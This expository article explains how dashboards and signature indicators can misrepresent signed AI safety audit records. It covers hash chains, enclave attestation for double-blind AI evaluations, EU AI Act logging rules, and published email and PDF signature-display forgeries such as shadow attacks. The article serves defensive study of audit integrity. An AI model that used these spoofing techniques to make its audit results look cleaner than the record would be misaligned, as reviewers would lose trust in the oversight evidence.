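# When the display of AI safety evidence differs from the signed record behind it

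## AI audit records and what reviewers see of them

An AI safety audit examines how an AI system behaves, either by testing it before release or by reviewing what it did in use. The audit draws on an audit record, which stores data such as the prompts a tester sent, the answers the model gave, the tools it called and the scores a grader assigned. These records can run to thousands of entries, and few of the regulators, company safety boards and customers who act on them read every entry. Most read a display instead, meaning any page, chart, score or summary that stands in for the record.

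A digital signature or hash chain over an AI audit record makes later changes to the stored data detectable. But it usually does not cover the page on the reviewer's screen, so the page can differ from the record while the signature or hash chain remains valid.

Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 1,000 test prompts, and the chatbot gives harmful answers to four of them. Logging software stores all 1,000 exchanges with their grades, and another program signs the log. Some weeks later, a reviewer deciding whether the chatbot may go on sale looks at a dashboard but never opens the log. The dashboard shows a figure for harmful answers, a chart by topic, and a green tick beside the word "verified".

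### From the event to the reader's belief

The evidence in this example passes through six steps, and cryptography protects only the middle of the route.

| Step | In the example | Protection from cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The chatbot gives a harmful answer to prompt 417 | None |
| Record | Logging software stores the prompt, the answer and the grade | None until the seal exists; after that, anyone who checks can detect a change |
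| Seal | A signing program computes a signature over the log | Strong, while the signing key stays secret |
| Check | A second program tests the seal and outputs "valid" | Strong, if the program is sound and has the right key |
| Display | The dashboard shows the figure, the chart and the tick | Usually none |
| Belief | The reviewer concludes that four answers in 1,000 were harmful | None |

Signing protects an audit record from when the signing program runs until the checking program outputs its verification result, which is valid, invalid or impossible to check. If the logging software recorded an entry incorrectly before then, the entry is still signed in the same way as a correct one. After the check, ordinary web software displays the record and the result. The green tick is an indicator, the part of a display that reports a verification result, and the code that draws the chart typically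 draws the tick too.

### Hashes, hash chains and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to an input that produces it, or find two inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a fingerprint for a file of any size.

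A hash chain applies this to a log, one entry at a time. Each link is the hash of the previous link together with the new entry:

link *i* = H(link *i*−1, entry *i*)

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces the idea to earlier work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents. A toy version with ordinary arithmetic shows why it works. The chain starts at 523. Each entry's link is calculated by multiplying the previous link by 37, adding 1 if the grade is "harmful" or 0 if it is "harmless", and keeping the last three digits. Suppose someone then changes only the second grade, from "harmful" to "harmless".

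| Entry | Original grade | Original link | Grade after the change | Link after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless | 351 | harmless | 351 |
| 2 | harmful | 988 | harmless | 987 |
| 3 | harmless | 556 | harmless | 519 |
| 4 | harmless | 572 | harmless | 203 |

Entries 3 and 4 are the same in both versions, but their links differ, because each link carries the effect of everything before it. In the 1,000-prompt log, a change to entry 417 would alter 584 links, from number 417 to number 1,000. A checker only has to compare the last one. (The toy rule would be easy to cheat, since it has only a thousand possible links. SHA-256 has about 10^77.)

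With the chain alone, somebody who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later link, leaving a consistent chain. Only a person who kept a copy of the old final link would notice. A digital signature makes such a change detectable. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature over the final link, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature matches the link. A forger without the private key can still recompute the chain but cannot sign the new final link. To check the log, a program recomputes all the links from the stored entries, compares the last one with the signed one, and tests the signature.

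Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric is a working but still experimental system for recording the runs of AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. It packs the model calls, tool calls and other recorded effects of one run into a single file. It then signs the whole file, gets a timestamp from an outside authority, and adds an entry to a log that accepts only additions. The checking program rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried, but anyone who holds the signing key can still sign a false record.

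Seals of this sort are not standard. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also reviewed the official documentation, as of June 2026, of eleven common tools for recording what agents do and found that none of them makes its stored records tamper-evident. An administrator can edit or delete database entries without leaving a trace. A reviewer who reads a dashboard built on such a tool is therefore relying on the administrator as well as the display.

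### Attestation from protected hardware

A signature identifies the key that signed a record, but not the program that produced it. This matters in AI testing because an outsider wants to know that the stated test ran on the stated model. Attestation, a signed statement from protected hardware about which program the hardware ran, provides part of this evidence.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism, starting with the chip. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the resulting list of hashes is signed with a key that traces back to the chip. The software then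 runs inside an enclave, a shielded area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the cloud company that owns the machine cannot read it.

Before sending any data, an outsider asks for this signed report and supplies a random number that must appear in it, so an old report can't be reused. They check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hashes in the report with those of the software they expect. Comparing hashes is of little use unless someone can tell which software each hash stands for. Trask and colleagues therefore want reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical program with the same hash.

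The outsider still has to trust that the chip maker and the cloud company are not colluding, and that the chip maker has kept its secrets. The attested software may also have flaws. Attestation identifies a program, but somebody still has to read the code to judge whether it is good. Within these limits, attestation extends protection back to the program that ran the test and wrote the record. It normally doesn't protect the display of the result on a reviewer's ordinary laptop.

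### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, gives the fullest published design for an attested AI safety test. It is meant for cases where a company will not share its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the auditor will not share the test questions because the company could train on them. Each side encrypts its material and loads it into an enclave that neither controls.

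The protocol has three stages. In the first, which is optional, the enclave compresses the model to fit the available memory and attests that the compressed version came from the original. In the second, the enclave runs the auditor's code and dataset against the model. The code outputs "a single aggregated result", and an attestation ties that result to the hashes of the model, the code and the dataset. The result and attestation go into a public log. In the third, a fresh enclave loads the model for later users, stops if its hash does not match the audited one, and returns each answer with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

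For the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. They used three standard benchmarks with 500 prompts each: multiple-choice questions, summaries of news articles, and a toxicity test built from real messages to chatbots, fewer than 2% of which were attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The compressed model gave toxic output for 12 of the 500 toxicity prompts (2.4%), compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The gap was wider on the multiple-choice questions, where the compressed model got 51.4% right and the uncompressed model 58.9%. A score for the compressed model therefore only approximates the full model's score.

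The prototype's enclave produced about two tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The headline figure of 21.7 times the GPU's cost is for the processor without the enclave; with the enclave, the ratio is about 48. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times once the method runs on GPUs that have their own enclaves.

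An outsider who checks the attestation can establish that genuine hardware ran this exact code, with this exact dataset, on this exact model, and produced this number. The outsider sees only the number. The twelve toxic replies never leave the enclave, so nobody outside can tell whether they were rude jokes or something much worse. Applied to the 1,000-prompt example, the protocol would publish a figure such as 0.4% with strong proof of where it came from, but outsiders could not read the four answers behind it.

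*Cove*, a later framework from 2026, makes the approach more general by replacing the custom protocol for each kind of audit with reusable attested steps that several mutually distrustful parties can combine. Its code is public.

### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

In August 2026 the method was extended to a commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave, where the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test prompts. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

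Two organisations tested Google's Gemini model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit evaluator, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. Both tests used PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined. Each side submits its code and secrets, and nothing runs until both have approved. Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

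The attestation was meant to show the testers that the enclave was running the agreed software, and therefore that their prompts would stay private. Trask and colleagues acknowledge three limits to this assurance. Some of the code that runs Gemini is proprietary, and rewriting it with open components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted the setup knowing it could not inspect everything. Outsiders cannot independently reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report. Google therefore owned the model, provided the cloud and took part in the check, so an outsider who distrusts Google gets less assurance than the design was meant to provide.

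AVERI was better placed to read the record than an outsider is under *Attestable Audits*, because its staff decrypted the model's outputs and judged them directly. Later readers depend on what AVERI passes on. Trask and colleagues describe the method but give no scores, so readers of their report can't tell how the model performed.

They eventually want an equivalent of the "HTTPS lock icon", the padlock that web browsers have used to mark an encrypted connection. Such an icon would put the entire verification result into one small indicator. Checking an attestation today means comparing long hashes and tracking software dependencies, which few people will ever do.

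### What the EU AI Act requires

European law covers the same material in two articles, one on logs and one on the people who oversee the system. Both apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes remote biometric identification.

Article 12, as published on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and support monitoring once the system is on the market. For remote biometric identification, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

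Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on automated output.

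Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I.

Article 12 does not require a signature, a hash or any other seal, so a provider could comply while keeping logs that an administrator can edit. Article 14 addresses interfaces but does not mention the logs.

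## What it means for a display to match a signed record

A display diverges from a signed record when it leads a competent reader to believe something about the record that the verified record does not support. A dashboard can therefore match the log behind it even though the two look different.

A competent reader understands the subject and reads the labels and notes on the page, but does not open the log. The verified record is the exact data that the checking program tested. It supports a belief if someone with enough time could confirm the belief from that data. Intent is not part of the definition, because a careless rounding rule can leave the reader with the same false belief as a deliberate fraud.

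### "What you see is what you sign"

Specialists in electronic signatures met this problem in the 1990s, because a court may hold people to a contract they signed on a screen. In 1998 the cryptographers Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen discussed a requirement called "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS, which means that the document on the signer's screen should be the one the signature covers.

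*Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* (Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, 2005) calls the slogan "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong". A signature covers a string of bits, but the signer sees only the letters and pictures that software produces from them, which are one of many possible representations. The slogan also leaves out what the recipient sees, which matters too in a legal dispute.

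Lioy and colleagues divide the problem in two. The same bits have to reach both the signing device and the software that draws the document, and a well-designed system can guarantee that. The harder part is what the drawing software does with them. If F_S stands for everything the signer's computer does to turn a document into a picture, and F_V for what the verifier's computer does, they require:

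F_S(document) ≡ F_V(document)

The sign ≡ means "has the same meaning as". The requirement must hold for every verifier, on any computer, at any time after signing. The two pictures can look different as long as they have the same meaning. For example, a poor-quality fax of an order is still a valid order if the recipient can tell that it is complete and unambiguous.

This weaker requirement survives the objection because it compares two displays that people can see. But Lioy and colleagues leave it to later work to model exactly when two displays have the same meaning, and the requirement is harder to apply to audit records. A program usually signs an audit log, so there is no signer's screen to compare with the reviewer's. Even when there are two displays to compare, they can meet the requirement while both mislead, as when the evaluator's and reviewer's dashboards hide the same four harmful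 answers. An audit display therefore has to be compared with the verified record itself, as someone who knows the record's format would read it.

### A display as a function of the record

In mathematics, a function gives exactly one output for each input. *A Canonical Representation of Data-Linear Visualization Algorithms* (2014) defines a visualization as a function from a table to a list of drawing instructions. An audit display can be described the same way, as a function from a record to a page.

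Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, used this view to find faults in charts. Their method is to change the data, redraw the picture and ask whether the two changes correspond. In simplified form:

draw(α(data)) = ω(draw(data))

α is a change to the data, and ω is the corresponding change to the display. If α changes four grades from "harmless" to "harmful", ω should be something a reader would notice, such as a taller bar.

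The same data should always produce the same picture. Kindlmann and Scheidegger use the term "hallucinator" for cases where the picture changes but the data does not. *Teru Teru Bōzu* (2023) gives the example of a crowded scatterplot in which some dots cover others, so drawing them in a different order changes what a reader sees. This property matters more for signed records, because anything else the picture depends on, such as a template, a font or a second database, is not covered by the signature unless someone has signed it too. The verified record alone should therefore determine what the display means.

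Different data should also look different. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (2020) uses the term "confusers" for visualizations that look identical although the data behind them differ dramatically. No summary can avoid confusers. For example, there are about 41 billion ways to choose which four of 1,000 prompts failed, and the line "4 harmful answers" looks the same for all of them. According to *What are Table Cartograms Good for Anyway?* (2021), every visualization has confusers, and designers must choose them to suit the task.

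Which differences matter depends on what the reader needs to know. Let q(record) be the correct answer to the reader's question. A display can answer that question only if some rule g recovers the answer from the picture:

g(draw(record)) = q(record), for every possible record

If two records have different correct answers but produce the same picture, no such rule g exists, because it would have to give two answers for one picture.

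A display can satisfy all of this and still mislead. A dashboard that used green for harmful answers and red for harmless ones would give every record its own picture, but most people would read it backwards. *Designing for Disclosure in Data Visualizations* (2025) lists two related faults: "jumblers", where viewers can see a change but can't readily interpret it, and "misleaders", where the picture changes strikingly without a comparable change in the data. The definition of divergence refers to a reader's belief because the mathematics of a display doesn't determine how people will interpret it.

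### Rounding to "100% passed"

Two signed logs each cover 1,000 prompts. One contains four harmful answers and the other contains none. A dashboard that rounds the pass rate to a whole percentage shows 100% for both.

| Harmful answers in 1,000 | Exact pass rate | Whole percentage | One decimal place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
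| 6 | 99.4% | 99% | 99.4% |

The arithmetic is correct and both signatures are valid, but both logs are displayed as "100% passed", so a reader can't tell from the display whether any answer was harmful. Rounding can hide more failures in larger tests. With 10,000 prompts, up to 50 failures still round to 100%, and up to five round to 100.0% when the figure has one decimal place.

Suppose a signed record shows 4 harmful answers in 1,000, and the display rounds the pass rate to "100% passed". Readers expect rounding in a figure such as 73%, but "100% passed" is also the ordinary way to say that everything passed. A note such as "to the nearest whole percentage" removes the divergence, because a careful reader would then conclude only that at most five answers were harmful, which the record supports. The display would still be useless to someone who needs to know whether any were harmful. "4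 harmful answers in 1,000" gives that information in no more space.

How much harm the rounding does depends on the decision being made. A company whose rule allows ten harmful answers in 1,000 would make the same decision with either log. But a regulator who wants to read every harmful answer would not know that there were any.

### Four ways for a reader to end up wrong

| Case | Signed log | Dashboard | Divergence? |
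|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | Four harmful answers | "0 harmful answers", from an older copy of the log | Yes |
| False indicator | Someone changed an entry after signing, so the check outputs "invalid" | Green tick beside "verified" | Yes |
| Misleading omission | Four harmful answers | "100% passed" | Yes, if the reader concludes that none failed |
| False record | No harmful answers, because the logging software stored four of them as harmless | "0 harmful answers" | No |

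A page has wrong content when it shows something other than what the checking program tested. If the page shows an older copy that happens to agree with the signed log, the reader's belief is true only by luck.

A false indicator is a tick that appears although the check failed, never ran, or established less than the tick implies. The content beside it may still be right. Email and PDF programs have produced well-documented examples of both wrong content and false indicators. In a recent case from mathematics, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the proof checker Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof. A command that lists a proof's assumptions did reveal an extra one, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within days.

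Misleading omission is the hardest case to define, because every summary omits something. An omission is a divergence only when it leads the reader to believe something the record does not support. A page headed "Hate speech results" can leave out the cyberattack prompts without misleading anyone. If the same page were headed "Safety results", readers might think the chatbot passed everything.

A display can match a signed record that is false. Suppose a chatbot gave four harmful answers, but the log records zero and the display shows zero. The reviewer is wrong about the chatbot but right about the log, so this is not a divergence, although it does just as much damage to the final decision. Improving the display would not help, and comparing it with the log would not reveal the error. Finding it takes separate evidence of what the chatbot did. If "divergence" covered this case, the word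 would mean only that the reader is wrong about something, and would no longer identify the part that needs repair.

The wording of a display can obscure the difference between a valid signature and a true record. A tick beside "signature valid" is accurate even when the record is false, but a tick beside "results verified" may lead the reader to believe that somebody confirmed the grades, which a signature cannot establish. If the record is false, the second tick is false as well.

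### Fonts, changing documents, time zones and truncated lists

A text document stores each letter as a number, which the signature covers, and a font supplies the shape the reader sees. Alsaid and Mitchell report in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures* that Jøsang and colleagues showed in 2002 that font substitution can make the same document display with different meanings on different computers. This is wrong content, even though nobody has changed the signed file. Switching from one ordinary typeface to another also changes every shape on the page but keeps the meaning, as with the poor-quality fax. A rule requiring identical pictures would reject both kinds of font change, whereas the definition of divergence rejects only the kind that changes the meaning.

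Documents whose displayed content changes after signing are harder to classify. Many file formats can hold macros or JavaScript, small programs that run when someone opens the file. *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents* (Kain, Smith and Asokan, 2002) examines how the viewed contents of a signed document can change without invalidating the signature. Alsaid and Mitchell report that its examples used Word, Excel, PDF and web pages. The person who prepares a document may not be the person who signs it. The signer may read one text and a later reader another, and the signature check outputs "valid" both times because the file has stayed the same.

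A display diverges from the signed record when the signed file includes a program that makes the displayed words depend on something such as the date. This is true even though the program is part of what was signed and produces exactly the text it was written to produce. A reader takes the words on the screen to be the words that the signer approved, and anyone who inspected the file would find that the record does not support that belief.

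Alsaid and Mitchell propose removing the dependence before anyone signs. The signing software gets a static version of the document, without programs, from the application that created it, and signs that version. The verifier's computer repeats the conversion and checks the signature against the result, so the verifier needs the same application. Alsaid and Mitchell concede that no system can fully withstand an attacker with access to the signer's or verifier's computer. An older solution, signing a picture of the page, avoids the need to understand the file format, but a picture takes more bandwidth and is much less flexible than an editable document.

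A display can safely depend on a setting outside the signed record, such as the reader's time zone, as long as the page shows the setting. Suppose a log entry records that tests finished at 23:30 UTC on 30 June, and a reviewer's computer in Singapore displays this as 07:30 on 1 July. If the page names the time zone, the reviewer can tell that both times refer to the same moment. If it doesn't, a reviewer checking whether the tests finished before a release on 1 July could reach the wrong answer.

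Truncated lists can mislead readers in much the same way. A reader who sees only the first 50 entries of a log may take them for the whole log, unless the page has a heading such as "50 of 1,000 entries". If the four harmful answers fall at random positions among the 1,000 entries, there is about an 81% chance that the first 50 contain none of them.

### The principles in the XML Signature standard

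The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, dealt with these problems in its standard for signing XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. Programs often transform an XML document before anyone signs or reads it, for example by selecting some parts or applying a style sheet, a set of rules for turning the data into a page. The standard's security advice has three headings: "Only What is Signed is Secure", "Only What is 'Seen' Should be Signed" and "'See' What is Signed".

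W3C's first principle is that a signature over part of a document does not protect the rest. The second is that a signature meant to express a person's consent should cover what that person saw, including any style sheet that shaped it. The third is that anyone who relies on the signature later should work from the transformed data it covers, not the original. In a passage that Alsaid and Mitchell quote, W3C adds that if a document refers to an external style sheet, the signer should sign that too. Otherwise someone could change the style sheet, and with it the resulting document, without invalidating the signature.

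People were already discussing this idea in December 1996, when Bob Briscoe raised the problem of downloadable fonts on a W3C mailing list. He wanted software to sign by default every resource a page refers to, including fonts. Another participant replied that the right default depends on the application.

The advice to signers is less relevant to an AI audit log, because a program usually signs the log before anybody looks at it. "See what is signed" applies directly. A dashboard that followed it would calculate its figures from the same data that passed the signature check. Its operator would also sign the template and the rounding rule, since these affect what the reader learns.

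Signing everything doesn't ensure that a reader can understand the page. W3C leaves the meaning of the signed data outside its signature standard and warns that the standard alone is not sufficient for communication and agreement between people. Developers who build applications for that purpose have to add rules for displaying the data. In *What You See Is What You Sign*, Scheibelhofer designed a trustworthy viewer for XML documents that people could use both to sign and to check signatures.

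### Pollack-inconsistency

Proof assistants are programs that check, one logical step at a time, whether a theorem follows from its assumptions. This is a much stronger check than a signature, which only detects changes to a file, but the display can still differ from what the program checked. In many of these systems, a small core called the kernel checks the proof, and a separate component called the pretty printer turns the kernel's internal data into notation that mathematicians can read.

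Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, asked how anyone could use a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as evidence for believing the theorem. Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, later named a property of proof assistants after Pollack. Kubota, writing to users of the proof assistant Isabelle, gives the definition of a Pollack-consistent system as one "able to correctly parse formulas that it printed itself". Parsing turns printed text back into internal data, so for every statement *t*:

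parse(print(*t*)) = *t*

A Pollack-inconsistent proof system can print a theorem that reads differently from the one its kernel proved. To pass the test for Pollack-consistency, a system must print each statement in a form that parses back to the original, so it cannot print two different statements the same way. A dashboard figure such as "4 harmful answers" cannot pass this test, because nobody can rebuild the 1,000 log entries behind it from the figure alone.

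*Stateless HOL* (Wiedijk, 2011) describes a modified version of the proof assistant HOL Light in which the problem can arise. A user can define X as 0, undo the definition, and then define X as 1. The kernel attaches the definition to each symbol, so it treats the two symbols as different, and nobody can combine them to prove that 0 = 1. But both symbols are named X, so a reader who saw the theorems "X = 0" and "X = 1" side by side would reasonably conclude that the system had proved a contradiction.

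*Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) reported ambiguous displays in HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Mizar, all four of the systems then prominent in formal mathematics. HOL Light did not display types, which specify what kind of object a variable stands for. A theorem could therefore appear to hold for everything when the kernel had proved it only for a type with a single member, where any two things are trivially equal. An irregular variable name could also make a harmless theorem read as the false claim that some number equals every number.

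Adams distinguishes a misleading printout from unsound reasoning in the proof assistant and from a correct proof of the wrong formal statement. A misleading printout displays the wrong content, because the reader sees a different statement from the one the kernel checked. A proof of the wrong statement resembles a false record, since a faithful display would reproduce the mistake.

The distinction matters because almost nobody reads a large formal proof in full. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, has about 500,000 lines of proof script. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits. Readers rely on the kernel to check the individual steps and look only at the final statement and its definitions, so a misleading printout affects the one part they check themselves.

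An auditor could ask for the formula in its full internal form, with every type and bracket. In an example from Adams, this expands one short line of HOL Light to six lines, and longer formulas become almost unreadable. The auditor can also replay the proof in a second system and read the theorem there.

Researchers are still working on how to print formulas faithfully. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports a flaw in the widely used software that decides which types Isabelle prints. One of the software's optimisations could leave out type information that a reader needs to recover the original formula.

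## Signature displays that failed in email and PDF software

The best-documented cases of a display differing from a signed record come from email programs and PDF viewers. Both have checked digital signatures for ordinary users since about the end of the 1990s, and researchers have repeatedly tested them with files built to deceive. In nearly every case, the software displayed something the signature did not cover, and nobody had broken the cryptography or stolen a key.

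The counts below describe old software versions, many of which the vendors have since patched, so they are not current failure rates. They also measure what a forger could do, not how often forgery happened. An AI audit dashboard, like this software, shows a verification result beside content that other code has drawn, so the reasons for the failures are more relevant to dashboards than the counts are.

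### Twenty-five email programs

OpenPGP and S/MIME are the two standards for signing email. They differ mainly in how a reader learns whose key made a signature. S/MIME relies on certificates from organisations that vouch for key owners, while OpenPGP leaves users and their software to decide who owns a key. In their basic form, both sign only the body of an email, not the subject or the sender's address.

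In *Johnny, you are fired!*, Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2019) asked whether a forger could send an email that even an attentive user could not distinguish from a validly signed one. The forger in their tests could send any email under a false sender address. In some tests the forger also had an old signed message from the person being impersonated, or a key that the victim already trusted. The victim only had to open the email as usual, so awareness training would not have helped.

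Müller and colleagues tested 25 widely used email clients in their default settings. Forgeries succeeded in 14 of the 20 clients that supported OpenPGP and in 15 of the 22 that supported S/MIME. Outlook, Thunderbird, Apple Mail and the iOS Mail app each failed under at least one of the standards. They also tried well-known attacks on the mathematics of RSA signatures, and every client they could test resisted those attacks.

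The successful forgeries fell into five classes:

- S/MIME's container format can hold a message text in two places, and some clients checked the signature over one text while displaying the other.
- Most OpenPGP clients leave the check to a separate program, GnuPG, and some misread its report, so that words from the forger passed for a result from GnuPG.
- An email can consist of several parts, and some clients verified a signed part that the reader could not see while displaying an unsigned part.
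- Some clients verified the forger's own genuine signature but displayed another person's name as the sender.
- Some clients drew their "valid signature" mark inside the message area, where a forger could draw an identical mark without any signature.

In the clearest example, Müller and colleagues used a note that Phil Zimmermann, who invented PGP, the program behind OpenPGP, had signed and published in 2001. They sent an email that led Apple Mail, running an OpenPGP plugin, to verify the signature on that note and report it as valid beside the words "Johnny, You are fired!" The check was correct because Zimmermann had signed the note, but Apple Mail did not display the note.

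### Perfect, partial and weak forgeries

Müller and colleagues graded each forgery by how far a user would have to look to notice it. A perfect forgery looks the same as a validly signed email, however many details the user opens. A partial forgery looks the same at first, but further clicks can reveal it. A weak forgery immediately shows contradictory signs, such as a "verified" notice in the message without the check mark that normally appears elsewhere in the window. They counted only perfect and partial forgeries as successful attacks.

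| Best forgery achieved | OpenPGP clients | S/MIME clients |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 7 |
| Partial | 4 | 8 |
| Weak | 4 | 6 |
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Total tested | 20 | 22 |

The headline result depends a good deal on partial forgeries, especially for S/MIME. Counting only perfect forgeries would reduce the failures to 10 of 20 OpenPGP clients and 7 of 22 S/MIME clients. Müller and colleagues suspected that even partial forgeries would escape unwitting users, but they ran no user study. Their scale measures what people could notice on the screen, and people may notice far less.

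The OpenPGP plugin for one client, Airmail, had a fault in the signature check itself. It accepted invalid signatures, so even a display that accurately showed the result would have misled the reader.

Müller and colleagues told the vendors about all the flaws they found. The flaw in GnuPG's reports affected versions before 2.2.8, and related flaws in Enigmail, an OpenPGP plugin for Thunderbird, affected versions before 2.0.7. Their paper does not give the number of other products that were fixed.

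One repair, accepting only fully signed emails, would make OpenPGP clients reject legitimate messages, because mailing lists and forwarding often produce emails with both signed and unsigned parts. All but one S/MIME client already reported a valid signature only if it covered the whole email, while five OpenPGP clients let a forger hide the signed part completely.

### Why "valid" is ambiguous in a PDF

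A program can edit a PDF without rewriting the file by appending the changes to the end, along with a new index that the viewing software uses to find which version of each page, font or picture to draw. The PDF standard calls this an incremental update. A digital signature in a PDF specifies the range of bytes it covers, normally the whole file at signing except the space that holds the signature itself. Anything appended later lies outside that range.

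The standard cannot forbid all additions to a signed file, because people need some of them. When two companies sign the same contract in turn, the second signature is an addition. If every addition invalidated earlier signatures, the first company's signature would fail as soon as the second company signed. People also fill in forms and attach comments after somebody has signed.

"Valid" could therefore mean that the signed bytes are intact, that nobody has changed the document since signing, or that all later changes are of a permitted kind. Cryptography can establish only that the signed bytes are intact. To check the rest, the viewing software has to inspect whatever follows those bytes and determine whether it is harmless. It may show the combined result as a single green bar, which most readers will take to mean that the signer approved the page they see.

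### Altered invoices and online validation services

Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues (2019), in *1 Trillion Dollar Refund*, tested 22 PDF viewers with altered copies of signed documents. A viewer failed if it displayed the altered content but showed the same signature information as for the original, both in the bar that appears on opening the file and in the more detailed panel behind it. Of the 22 viewers, 21 failed. Adobe Acrobat, for example, displayed false content in a document that Amazon had signed, along with a statement that the document had not changed since signing.

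Four viewers reported a signature as valid even though it was missing information. Eleven missed changes appended after signing. Seventeen accepted files in which new content had displaced the signed content. Some viewers failed in more than one of these ways.

Mladenov and colleagues' attacks also worked against six of eight online validation services. These services report on a signature without displaying the document, so the user sees only an indicator. Of the other two services, one rejected even valid documents, so the researchers could not evaluate it, and the other was a newer version of a service whose older version failed.

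The researchers traced the failures to two causes. The PDF specification described signatures but gave no procedure for checking them, so each developer invented one. Viewers also tolerate errors because users want to open damaged files, so they displayed pages from files that a strict check would have rejected. The researchers worked with vendors through Germany's federal computer emergency team. A later study from the same university reported that the vendors' countermeasures stopped all of these attacks.

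### Shadow attacks on signed PDFs

The later study, *Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021), tested the patched viewers against a forger who helps prepare the document, such as an employee who drafts a contract for a manager to sign. The forger hides a second version of the content in the draft. After the manager reads and signs the harmless version, the forger reveals the hidden one by making a change that the viewers permit. The earlier fixes did not help because the file is well formed throughout.

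Of 29 PDF viewers, 16 displayed the hidden content and reported the signature as valid. Ten more had a limited version of the fault. They gave the same warning for replaced content as for a legitimate second signature, so readers could not tell from it which had happened.

The three that resisted the attacks were the macOS versions of Master PDF Editor, PDF Editor 6 Pro and PDFelement. The study counted each operating system's version separately, and the Windows versions of the same programs reported valid signatures on files that the macOS versions marked as invalid. The macOS versions resisted because they treated a signature as invalid if anything had been added to the signed file, so they would also have rejected an honest contract to which a second person had added a signature.

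Before Mainka and colleagues contacted its developers, LibreOffice reported a signature as invalid only if bytes inside the signed range had changed. This is a defensible meaning of "valid", but it let an appended update replace everything a reader saw. The researchers persuaded the developers to mark such documents as invalid even when the signed bytes were intact. Adobe chose to compare the document with and without the update.

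On 7 December 2020, seven months after the reports, the researchers found that vendors had fixed 15 of the 26 affected applications. Five of the other 11 had received no update. Some vendors never replied.

### Certified PDFs

The author of a PDF can also certify it, which means signing it and specifying which later changes are permitted. The strictest level permits no changes, the next permits filling in forms and adding signatures, and the loosest also permits annotations such as comments and highlighting. *Breaking the Specification* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2021) examined what someone could do within these permissions. An annotation can contain text or an image and can be placed anywhere on the page, including over the certified text. An added signature can also cover text.

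They tested 26 applications, again counting each operating system's version separately. The top bar still showed a valid certification in 15 applications when the file contained misleading annotations, and in eight when it contained misleading signatures. The files complied with the PDF specification, so the specification was at fault as well as the applications.

Rohlmann and colleagues judged each attack at three levels: the bar at the top of the window, the detailed signature panel, and the list of annotations. When the files followed the specification, every application with an annotation list showed the false annotation there. But when the researchers also exploited programming errors, they could keep it out of the list in 15 applications, so a user who inspected every panel would have found nothing wrong.

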